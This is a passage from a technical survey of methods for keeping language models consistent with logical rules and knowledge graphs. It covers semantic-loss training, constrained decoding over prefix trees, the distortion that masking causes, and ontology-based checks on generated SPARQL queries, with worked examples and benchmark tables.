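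The gap between 0.96 and 0.03 mostly reflects a failure of the baseline, because ordinary training taught the model to answer "false" to nearly everything. With 107 mixed statements (10% of the total), ordinary training reached 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 for semantic loss with the same number. So the choice of training facts caused the collapse. Calanzone and colleagues didn't test the most informative baseline, which would be ordinary training on the 796 statements plus everything the rules imply about those seven entities.

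With 5% mixed data, semantic loss made the model more consistent but no better at identifying true statements. The share of rules obeyed rose from 83% to 92%, while the F1 score for all statements stayed at 0.81. The difference between consistency and truth is even clearer in the collapsed model, which still obeyed 72% of the rules triggered by its few "true" answers.

*On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in every ordinary fine-tuning run on two kinds of question about cause and effect. Models trained with semantic loss did not collapse, and scored 70.4% and 68.6%. But on adversarial tests the collapsed models scored anywhere from 43% to 71%, so a model that had learned nothing useful could score about as well as one that had. The paper recommends checking the distribution of answers as well as accuracy.

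LoCo-LM training puts rules only into the loss, so it cannot guarantee that the model's answers will follow them. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* that such methods lack this guarantee because no symbolic reasoning takes place when the model answers. A solver does apply the rules at that point, but Calanzone and colleagues note that it can guarantee consistency only among the facts in a single call.

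### Does the training carry over?

Calanzone and colleagues attribute the success on unseen entities to their similarity to the training entities. Most of the 85 entities are animals, and the training set included an albatross, an ant and an ape. A model trained to apply "if bird, then animal" to an albatross needs to generalize only slightly to apply it to a sparrow.

The 2025 paper tests how well the training carries over to other kinds of rule. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B in three ways: with if-then rules and known facts, with a rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, and with everything combined. The scores are averages over four ways of phrasing the question:

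| Llama 2-7B | Factuality (F1) | If-then rules obeyed | Negation rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.27 | 45% | 34% |
| If-then rules and facts | 0.98 | 99% | 1% |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 14% | 48% |
| All combined | 0.75 | 76% | 82% |

The model trained only on if-then rules looked almost perfect except on the negation test, where it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". Training on the combined rules mostly fixed this, but factuality fell from 0.98 to 0.75. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended use, or on all of them if in doubt. They also say the training doesn't harm fluency, although the combined version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62.

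What counts as a model's belief depends heavily on how the question is worded. Without training, the model's factuality was 0.41 when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 0.03 when it had to answer "right" or "wrong". The combined version's factuality varied much less, from 0.73 to 0.80 across the four phrasings.

They then tried the models on EntailmentBank, a collection of science arguments such as "the ice melts, melting is a phase change, so the ice undergoes a phase change". The if-then model satisfied 99% of these unseen rules in the yes-or-no version. But every statement in the collection counts as true, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. The model answered "yes" 2,557 times, gave 78 invalid answers and never answered "no". The combined model, which answered "no" 486 times, satisfied only 62–64% of the rules. This test therefore provides no evidence that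 the if-then model can reason about new subjects.

A test with ConceptNet, the graph of everyday concepts, is more encouraging. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, then asked it about 432 more specific kinds. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for the original model with two examples in its prompt. They kept only properties that the specific kind shares with its class, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would also apply a class's properties to the exceptions.

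None of these rules involves adding up shares across several companies. But if the stakes in MyBank are fixed, a program could turn part of the control rule into a simpler one that semantic loss can handle. AlphaCorp holds 40% of MyBank, so controlling either Beta Corp Spa (24.5%) or Alpha2Corp (11%) takes it past 50%. The simpler rule is "if AlphaCorp controls Beta Corp Spa or Alpha2Corp, it controls MyBank". A change in the stakes could change this rule and require new training.

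### Many facts at once

A rule about two facts has four combinations to check, but one about 30 facts has more than a billion. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling each rule into a logical circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that groups the combinations. Take the rule "if it is a bird or it breathes, it is an animal". Of the eight combinations, five are allowed, and they fall into two groups:

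- It is an animal, and the other two answers don't matter.
- It isn't an animal, isn't a bird and doesn't breathe.

With beliefs of 0.9 for "bird", 0.8 for "breathes" and 0.6 for "animal", the probability of the rule is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.608

The circuit can add the two groups because they never overlap, and it can multiply within a group because each factor concerns a different fact. The calculation time is proportional to the circuit's size. Compiling one of BeliefBank's rules and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. But some rules have no compact circuit, and in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the number of facts.

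### Why free text is harder

All of this works on yes-or-no answers, where each belief is the probability of a single token. In ordinary text, however, each token depends on all the earlier ones. Even computing the exact probability that the tenth token will be "BetaCorp" requires summing over every possible sequence of nine tokens before it, or about 2 × 10⁴² sequences with a vocabulary of 50,000. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, explain that no efficient exact method is likely to exist for such models in general, even for a condition on a single token.

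Their solution is to examine only the neighbourhood of a text that the model has actually produced. Suppose a model writes sentences of the form "___ controls ___", the rule is that the two names must differ, and the model's probabilities are:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| AlphaCorp controls BetaCorp | 0.4 |
| BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp | 0.3 |
| BetaCorp controls BetaCorp | 0.2 |
| AlphaCorp controls AlphaCorp | 0.1 |

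The rule holds with a probability of 0.7. For a longer text nobody could write out this table, so the pseudo-semantic loss estimates the probability as follows:

1. The model generates a sample, say "AlphaCorp controls BetaCorp".
2. For each position, the program tries every alternative while keeping the rest of the sample. If the second name stays BetaCorp, the first is AlphaCorp with a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. If the first stays AlphaCorp, the second is BetaCorp with a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.
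3. It treats the positions as independent and uses a circuit to add up the allowed combinations: 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.6.
4. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, where the exact value would be 0.36.

The estimate is rough and varies from sample to sample, but the training procedure can use it to identify which nearby texts would break the rule. It also requires a lot of computation, since the basic algorithm must score a million variants of a 20-token text when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

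Ahmed and colleagues report large improvements on Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest path across a map, where the conditions for a valid answer are easy to write as a program. They also made a language model's output much less toxic by penalising a list of words, while barely reducing its ability to predict text. Factual rules are harder to express this way, because the same relation can be worded in many ways, and the rule has to cover all of them. The sample in the example also fully satisfies its rule but is false, because BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp.

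### Rules as regions

With semantic loss, a model has to learn a rule from many individual cases. Mousavi and Termehchy discuss a geometric alternative that would build the rule in for all cases at once. It represents each class as a region, such as a box or a cone, and each entity as a point. On a single axis, "person" might cover the numbers from 0 to 10 and "employee" those from 2 to 4, so any point inside "employee" is also inside "person". If "employee" ran from 8 to 12 instead, it would extend 2 beyond "person", and a training loss could penalise the excess until the region fitted.

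They propose connecting such regions to a language model by adding two tasks to its training. In one, the model predicts the type of the next word, such as the name of a president. In the other, it uses those types to predict the word itself. The system would generate text by combining the predictions from both tasks with the model's usual ones.

Training a whole model on many rules takes a lot of compute, so they also suggest prefix-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a few vectors placed before the input. The model can attend to these vectors as if they were words. Each rule could have its own prefix.

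Their preliminary experiments with Llama 2-7B tested neither idea. They asked the model to write a sentence containing three to five given words, and compared ways of enforcing this through the prompt and the choice of tokens. With the best prompt, the model used all the words only 39% of the time. A hard constraint on which tokens the model could choose raised this to 100%, but took about 23 seconds per sentence instead of 2 and produced worse sentences. The experiments did not measure whether the sentences were true.

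The later work on LoCo-LMs uses the probabilities of answers instead of regions. In the closest system that Calanzone and colleagues mention, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2023) used semantic loss to build rules into entity vectors. They tested it on puzzles about invented families, using encoder-only models, which, like BERT, read text but don't generate it. This is still far from a large language model that generates sentences consistent with the regions in an ontology.

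### How well do models obey rules without such training?

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, use the calculation behind semantic loss to test models instead of training them. They point out that some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. If every belief is 0.5, an if-then rule holds with a probability of 0.75, while "exactly one of these two is true" holds with only 0.5. Their score corrects for this:

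score = (probability of the rule − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, the model with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6 about the albatross scores (0.64 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.44, which is worse than chance. The model with a low belief that the albatross is a bird scores 0.84, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the shortcut.

This may help to explain their most surprising result. They tested 12 small and medium-sized open models on facts from knowledge graphs, such as "if a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal". The table gives the percentage of cases in which the smallest and largest model of each family beat chance:

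| Family | If-then rules | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 12 billion parameters) | 79.7 → 45.2 | 18.5 → 19.2 |
| Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) | 68.7 → 50.0 | 23.1 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | 82.8 → 64.1 | 17.2 → 20.9 |

Larger models satisfied if-then rules less often. In the smallest Gemma model, the average belief in the conclusion was 0.17 higher than in the premise, while in the largest it was 0.24 lower. Larger models may simply have a stronger belief that a Golden Retriever is a dog, so their belief that it is a mammal is more likely to fall below that level when "mammal" seems a less natural way to finish the sentence. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The poor results on negation are harder to dismiss, since no model beat chance in more than about 23% of cases.

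Part of the difficulty is that the probability of a next word doesn't measure belief that a statement is true. "A computer is not an airplane" is true, but the smallest model tested gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "is not", because so many other words could follow. Each probability is therefore rescaled according to how many continuations are plausible. The results depend on this adjustment, although they were stable across several versions of it.

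Richardson and colleagues also measure the strictness of a rule in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that random truth values satisfy it. An if-then rule is satisfied by three of the four combinations of true and false, which gives 0.42 bits. Adding the known fact that the albatross is a bird leaves one combination in four and raises the figure to 2 bits. Ordinary next-word training requires every token of a text to be correct, so a text of 100 tokens carries 100 bits. They conclude that replacing ordinary training with weaker logical rules may not give a stronger learning signal. They did no training, but their argument is consistent with the LoCo-LM results, in which rules worked best with known facts attached.

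### Rules written by machines

Someone has to write the rules in logical form before any of these methods can use them. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested whether language models can do this from a description in plain English. They gave three open models 18 tasks, including Sudoku and recognising what a car may do in traffic, along with a list of the variables to use. They compared each formula the models wrote with an expert's.

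The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, while the two smaller ones did so for 12 and 11. Of these 41 formulas, 37 allowed exactly the same combinations as the expert's. Two were too permissive, and one allowed some invalid combinations while excluding some valid ones. The last, from Qwen3-8B, was so strict that it allowed only 2% of the valid combinations.

They used the formulas in networks that give every forbidden combination a probability of zero. The strict formula forbade most of the correct labels, so a network using it could never output them, and its F1 score was 0.11 lower than with the expert's formula. The two permissive formulas did little harm, because a network can learn from examples to avoid wrong answers that a formula allows. Semantic loss would penalize violations of the strict formula instead of ruling them out, but the penalty would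 still push the model away from correct answers.

Bortolotti and colleagues got the best results with detailed descriptions and a convenient programming language for the output. Averaged over all models and formats, the F1 score against the expert's formulas was 0.455 with detailed descriptions and 0.330 with less detailed ones.

A formula can also be false even if it matches its description perfectly. For example, Calanzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", which is false for penguins, one of BeliefBank's 85 test entities.

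## Can a model be made to say only what the graph contains?

Unlike a semantic loss, constrained decoding can rule out some answers completely, because a program removes forbidden tokens before the model picks the next one. To apply this to a graph, the program must determine at each step which tokens could still lead to a fact in it. It usually does this with a prefix tree, or trie, which stores texts so that those with the same beginning share a branch.

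### A tree of permitted paths

A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the previous one ended. Here are three paths from MyBank:

- MyBank → shareholder → AlphaCorp → controller → BetaCorp
- MyBank → shareholder → Beta Corp Spa → controller → AlphaCorp
- MyBank → shareholder → Alpha2Corp → controller → AlphaCorp

All three begin the same way, so the tree has a single branch as far as "shareholder" and then splits:

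```
MyBank → shareholder → AlphaCorp     → controller → BetaCorp
                     → Beta Corp Spa → controller → AlphaCorp
                     → Alpha2Corp    → controller → AlphaCorp
```

Suppose the model has written "MyBank → shareholder →" and, to keep things simple, each name is one token. The program sets every token outside the tree to zero and divides the others by their sum, which is 0.5:

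| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| GammaCorp (does not exist) | 0.40 | 0 |
| AlphaCorp | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Beta Corp Spa | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Alpha2Corp | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0 |

In practice, the program usually sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The result is the same, since the exponential of minus infinity is zero. If the model now picks "AlphaCorp", the tree allows only "controller → BetaCorp" next.

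The model ranked a nonexistent company highest, but the program now stops it from writing that name. However, this small tree also omits BetaCorp's stake in MyBank, so the program would block that true fact too.

Masking of this kind works well when a model has to choose from a long fixed list. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compared models with and without a prefix tree in 24 combinations of model and data set. The tree gave the best accuracy in 21, and every output was on the list. Only eight combinations had at least 95% of outputs on the list without the tree.

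### Graph-constrained Reasoning

The best-known system to apply this to a knowledge graph comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (a different Luo from the one behind KnowLA). It answers a question in six steps:

1. A program finds the entities that the question mentions and matches them to the graph.
2. A breadth-first search collects all paths of up to two links from those entities. It visits the direct neighbours first, then the neighbours' neighbours.
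3. The program writes each path as a line of text, splits it into tokens and stores it in a prefix tree.
4. A small language model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, writes a path under the constraint. Once the path is complete, the constraint ends and the model suggests an answer in ordinary text.
5. Beam search, which develops several candidate texts side by side, produces ten paths with ten suggested answers in one run.
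6. A general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads the paths and suggestions and writes the final answer, with no constraint.

To train the small model, Luo and colleagues took questions with known answers and found the shortest paths from the entities in each question to its answer in Freebase, a public graph of general knowledge. This gave about 210,000 training examples.

The system's test sets were WebQSP, with 1,628 questions, and the harder CWQ, with 3,531. A "hit" means that the system's answers to a question include at least one correct answer.

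| | WebQSP, hit | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, hit | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT, most consistent of several attempts | 83.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 48.1 |
| GNN-RAG+RA, an earlier graph system | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning, ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

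The gain over ChatGPT alone is large, though asking ChatGPT several times closes much of the gap on WebQSP. The best F1 scores are only about one point higher than those of the earlier graph system.

Both language models are necessary. When Luo and colleagues removed the small model and gave ChatGPT every two-link path instead, F1 fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. F1 was 57.0 on WebQSP and 39.4 on CWQ when they left out ChatGPT and used the small model's suggestions as final answers.

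Fine-tuning made an even bigger difference. With the constraint in place, Llama 3.1 8B led to a hit rate of 28.3% on WebQSP before fine-tuning and 92.7% after. ChatGPT wrote the final answers in both cases, and it scores 59.3% with no graph. So badly chosen paths appear to have made ChatGPT much worse, even though the paths were all real. A fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters reached 87.5%.

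They also removed the constraint and kept the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell clearly on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ, the harder test. Only 48.1% of the correct CWQ answers then came with a path that exists in the graph, so the constraint had mainly improved the stated reasoning on that test.

The system took 3.6 seconds per question on WebQSP. An agent called ToG, which explores the graph by calling a model repeatedly, took 16.1 seconds, while systems that look up paths and put them in the prompt took between 0.9 and 2.6. Identifying the entities and building the tree takes about 0.3 seconds. Most of the remaining time depends on the number of candidate paths, and going from one to 20 raised the total from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds.

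A new graph requires only a new tree, so Luo and colleagues also tried the system on other data without further training. They used 100 questions from each set:

| Test | Graph | ChatGPT, without → with | GPT-4o-mini, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Freebase | 85 → 92 | 89 → 94 |
| CommonsenseQA | ConceptNet | 79 → 85 | 91 → 94 |
| MedQA | A medical graph | 64 → 66 | 75 → 79 |

FreebaseQA uses the same graph as the training data, so only the other two datasets test transfer to an unfamiliar graph. The medical result matters most for specialised fields, but its gain of two to four questions out of 100 could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues suspect that choosing good paths in a medical graph takes medical knowledge that the small model lacks.

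### Extending the constraint after each triple

A tree of two-link paths can't include an answer that takes three links to reach. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that such limits can exclude an answer that the graph contains, and that accuracy scores alone don't reveal the cause. The limit probably hurts Graph-constrained Reasoning on CWQ, where its F1 was 64.5 for one-link questions and 43.8 for those with three or more links. Building a bigger tree didn't help on WebQSP, because the extra paths added more noise than useful facts.

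*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expands the set of allowed triples as the model writes. At first, the model may write only triples that involve an entity from the question. After each triple, the method adds all the triples that involve the entities just mentioned. Between triples, the model writes freely and can either start another triple or give its answer. The method needs no fine-tuning, only three worked examples and the text of the graph in the prompt.

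A new triple can start from any entity already mentioned, so the result doesn't have to be a single path. For MyBank, the model could list all four shareholders and then who controls each of them, which wouldn't fit in a single path. The model would still have to add up the shares in ordinary text.

Li and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without the constraint, which makes this the cleanest test of what masking itself contributes. The third test, 2WikiMultihop, has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage of questions where the model's top answer was correct:

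| | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9 → 91.1 | 72.1 → 75.6 | 80.9 → 84.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 → 90.3 | 67.5 → 70.8 | 80.0 → 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.2 → 92.7 | 71.4 → 73.8 | 80.0 → 83.0 |

The constraint raised accuracy every time, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Finding relevant facts helped more on CWQ, where accuracy rose by another 7.5 to 10.7 points when Li and colleagues replaced the graph in the prompt with a smaller one chosen by a trained retriever. The same change slightly lowered accuracy on WebQSP. Their scores aren't comparable with those of Graph-constrained Reasoning because they removed questions whose answers were missing from the graph.

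### What does "zero hallucination" mean?

Luo and colleagues describe their system as having "zero reasoning hallucination", by which they mean that every path the model writes exists in the graph. Their test result covers only the correct answers, 100% of which came with such a path. The tree guarantees that outcome, so the result confirms little more than that the software works.

With ChatGPT, the system's precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 80.0% on WebQSP and 61.1% on CWQ. About a fifth of the answers on WebQSP and two-fifths on CWQ were therefore wrong, even though all the paths were real. For the user, these false answers are still factual hallucinations.

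In one failure the paper describes, the model was asked which electorate Anna Bligh, an Australian politician, represents. It wrote a real path from Bligh to a government position she held, and from there to Queensland, then answered "Queensland", but her electorate was South Brisbane. In the paper's other example, the graph lacks the fact. Luo and colleagues don't count how often each problem occurs.

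The MyBank question has the same weakness. The path "MyBank → shareholder → AlphaCorp" is in the graph, but it leads to the tempting wrong answer.

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring relevance. For 4,843 of the 2WikiMultihop questions, the data set lists the triples that lead to the answer. The constraint reduced the share of the models' triples that were missing from the graph or unconnected to the earlier ones from 11–20% to zero. But the overlap with the listed triples, measured by F1, rose only from 66–76 to 69–80. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from other valid routes to the answer, but much of it is probably real facts that don't help answer the question.

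*Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) reports another analysis, based on hand-sorted failures of graph-guided systems. The most common failure was choosing the wrong relation or entity early, after which the search rarely returned to the right facts. In other cases, the system retrieved the correct answer but the language model missed it, for example because the graph used a different form of the name.

Masking the path can't prevent that last kind of error, because the final answer is ordinary text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, classify both systems as constraining the tokens of paths, and say that such constraints should not be confused with checks on meaning. The general model can misread or ignore a path, or it can answer correctly from memory, in which case the path doesn't explain the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations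 for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often answers come from exploring the graph, separately from how often they are correct.

A developer could partly close this gap by adding a second tree for the final answer that contains only the names the paths reached. This would prevent the model from inventing names, but it could still output a wrong name from the tree.

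### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also push a model towards the wrong path. Suppose MyBank owns a company called LeaseCo. The graph records this under "owner of" and lists MyBank's owners under "shareholder". When asked who owns MyBank, the model starts its path with "owner" with probability 0.6 and with "shareholder" with probability 0.4.

After "owner", the model would nearly always go on to name an owner. The graph has no such path, and the only permitted next word is "of", which has a probability of 0.01. Assume that LeaseCo then follows with certainty. After "shareholder", the permitted continuation "AlphaCorp" has a probability of 0.9. The two permitted paths compare as follows:

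| Path | Model's probability | Share of the permitted total | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyBank → owner of → LeaseCo | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 1.6% | 60% |
| MyBank → shareholder → AlphaCorp | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 98.4% | 40% |

The model gives the AlphaCorp path 60 times the probability of the LeaseCo path. But the program checks only whether a permitted ending exists, so it allows both first words. Once the model has written "owner", it has to continue with "of LeaseCo", however improbable that is. If the program always picked the most probable permitted token, it would choose LeaseCo every time. That path is in the graph, so the output would pass the test for "zero hallucination".

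Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a rule that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under this rule, the model began with 0 about half the time and had to finish with 00000, so only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

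The exact correction gives each permitted token a weight of

(model's probability of the token) × (probability that the model would then reach a permitted ending)

In the example, this gives 0.006 for "owner" and 0.36 for "shareholder", which are the correct proportions. Masking replaces the second factor with 1 for every permitted token, so it is exact only when that factor is the same for all of them. The factor is usually impractical to calculate, for the same reason that an exact semantic loss is impractical to calculate on free text.

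The formula in Luo and colleagues' paper partly avoids the problem. It sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero but doesn't rescale the others, so beam search can compare complete paths by the model's original probabilities. If both first words were among its ten candidates, it would rank AlphaCorp far above LeaseCo. Beam search can still drop a good path early if the first few tokens have low probabilities. Li and colleagues apply the softmax after masking, which rescales the probabilities at each token and makes their system more prone to the problem. Fine-tuning on paths from the graph should also help, since a model that has learned the graph's relation names will seldom start a path that it can't finish.

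### Correcting the distortion

If the tree is small, a program can calculate the model's original probability for every complete path. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) does this for lists of category labels. The amount of computation grows with the size of the tree.

Another exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without constraint and a program discards forbidden results. In the LeaseCo example, 36.6% of attempts would succeed, so the method would take about three attempts on average. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of attempts has no upper limit, and a model that doesn't know the graph might almost never write a permitted path.

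Park and colleagues developed a method called ASAp that adjusts its weights after each attempt. Suppose the first attempt ends in LeaseCo. The program records that only 1% of the probability after "owner" went to permitted continuations, and lowers the weight of "owner" from 0.6 to 0.006. "Shareholder" still has a weight of 0.4, so it has a 98.5% chance of being chosen on the next attempt. With enough attempts, the probabilities converge on the correct ones.

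ASAp's first attempt is no better than ordinary masking, though, and convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues ran Mistral-7B 2,000 times on each of a set of small programming problems. On one problem, ASAp found a correct solution 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, where masking's distortion happened to favour good programs, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same problems.

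Newer methods try to avoid these repetitions. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (*Approximately Aligned Decoding*, 2025) accept some distortion in return for less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (*The Parser Already Knows*, 2026) train a very small model to estimate the missing factor. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained texts which tokens tend to lead to a permitted ending. On a set of formal grammars, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Results on database queries were mixed, but only four were tested. The small model has to be trained for each grammar, which takes minutes, so the method suits a fixed format much better than a tree that changes with every question.

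Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, use the same weighting for conditions that no list of tokens can express, such as politeness. For each of the likeliest next tokens, their program does the following:

1. A second, faster model drafts a rough continuation.
2. A classifier scores the draft, for example for toxicity. The program also calculates how the score would change if the wording changed slightly.
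3. From this, the program estimates the average score of all texts similar to the draft.
4. It multiplies the token's probability by this estimate, and rescales the results.

The estimate of similar texts uses the same technique as Ahmed's earlier pseudo-semantic loss, but the language model needs no training. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B and 400 prompts, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in ten attempts fell from 37.25% to 0.25%. Generating several texts and keeping the least toxic one reduced the share to 2.75%.

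This is an impressive result, but the method makes violations rare rather than impossible. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on toxicity, sentiment and topic, not on facts. To use it for facts, a developer would need a classifier that can tell true sentences from false ones. A graph lookup wouldn't work, because it returns only yes or no and doesn't show how the score changes with the wording.

### What access does this need?

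The program has to change the model's scores before each token, so the simplest option is to run an open-weight model on the developer's own computers. Masking is now routine in this setup. Özgü and colleagues note that the masking tool XGrammar works inside vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models.

Commercial interfaces allow only part of this. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, introduced in 2024, lets a developer supply a format with a list of permitted values, and OpenAI's software does the masking. A short list of paths could fit in such a format, but Decoding on Graphs would need a new request with a new list after every triple. Correcting the distortion is harder, because ASAp needs the probabilities of the tokens that the mask removes, and commercial interfaces generally return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, if any.

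Graph-constrained Reasoning gets around this by splitting the work between two models. An open-weight model writes the paths. The stronger model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, receives them as ordinary text and so writes without any constraint.

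## Do rule checks catch wrong answers?

Checking the finished answer doesn't require the model's scores, so it works with commercial models too. Most of the checks covered here examine a database query instead of prose. The language model translates a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind, a program runs the query, and the model reports the results. This leaves the model less room to make up facts, but the query may still retrieve the wrong information.

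### How an ontology becomes a check

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate the idea with a small invented graph in which Dublin is a city. Under its ontology, only a person has a birth date, nothing is both a person and a city, and a birthplace links a person to a place. Suppose a user asks for the date of Dublin's founding, and the model writes (in slightly simplified notation):

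```
SELECT ?d WHERE { Dublin birthDate ?d }
```

This requests every value d for which the graph contains the triple (Dublin, birthDate, d). A program can check the query as follows:

1. It splits the query into triple patterns. Here there is only one.
2. It looks up the domain and range of each relation to find the class that each name or variable must belong to. Here, Dublin must be a person.
3. It compares these classes with one another and with the graph. Dublin is a city and no city is a person, so the program flags the query.
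4. It also flags any class or relation that the ontology doesn't list.
5. It runs the query and tests the classes of the entities involved in the same way.

If an entity has no recorded class, the verdict is "unknown", which doesn't count as a flag.

The same check wrongly flags a correct query for Dublin's population, because the graph stores populations but the ontology doesn't list that relation. It also misses an error when the user asks who founded Dublin. The model writes a query that returns the people born there, which passes because every class fits. A query that returned MyBank's largest shareholder instead of its ultimate controller would also pass, since both are companies.

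Even the error that was caught is weak evidence that the ontology helps. Dublin has no birth date in the graph, so the query returns nothing, and a program could notice that without any rules. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore compare every check with simply asking the model to try again whenever its query returns nothing.

### Testing the checks on UniProt

Their main test uses UniProt, a public database of proteins, and ontologies from three sources. The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes. A program built the data-derived ontology by listing the combinations of classes and relations that occur at least five times in the graph. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rest from a summary of the graph. For three of those, a program first masked the identifiers in the summary so the model couldn't easily rely on its memory of UniProt's ontology.

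Seven models answered 210 test questions three times each: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check. Each question came with a correct query, so Orzechowski and colleagues could tell which flags were right. They also introduced faults into correct queries, producing 9,753 faulty queries with changed answers, and kept 3,630 correct queries for comparison. Before running any test question, they registered their main claims, the statistical tests and the smallest differences that would count.

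These are the results on the models' real answers:

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Masked ontologies (average of three) | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Flagging every answer | 100% | 100% | 15.5% |

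The last row is the baseline. Because 15.5% of the answers were wrong, flags placed at random would be right 15.5% of the time. The curated ontology's flags were right 17.1% of the time, and the difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 6.3). It flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Flags from the data-derived and masked ontologies were right more often, but these ontologies missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

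The ontologies that Claude wrote from the unmasked summary varied a lot, although the model and instructions were the same each time. Two of them flagged 7–9% of the wrong answers. The third flagged 43.4%, along with 24.3% of the correct ones.

### Why artificial faults are easier to catch

All the checks did much better on the artificial faults. The curated ontology caught 60.1% of them and the data-derived one 75.6%. However, simply retrying when a query returned nothing caught 79.2%, with no false alarms. The table shows how this depends on the kind of fault:

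| Fault | Query returned nothing | Curated | Data-derived | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Item swapped for one of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Name swapped for another of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A change of meaning keeps the form of the query but changes what it retrieves, such as the largest value instead of the smallest. All the classes still fit, so checks against these three kinds of ontology caught none of the 245 examples. The models' real errors are more like those in the bottom two rows, since almost all their wrong answers came from queries that returned plausible results.

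Across UniProt and three other public graphs, two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed on the kind of error in 41 cases. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. Almost none of the 64 would have broken a structural rule, even with a perfect ontology.

The registered claims about the checks concern only the artificial faults. On correct queries, the curated ontology's false-alarm rate was 8.6 points higher than the data-derived ontology's (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 11.2) and 15.7 points higher than that of the masked ontologies (13.7 to 17.9). The data-derived ontology's detection rate for swaps between types was also 22.3 points higher.

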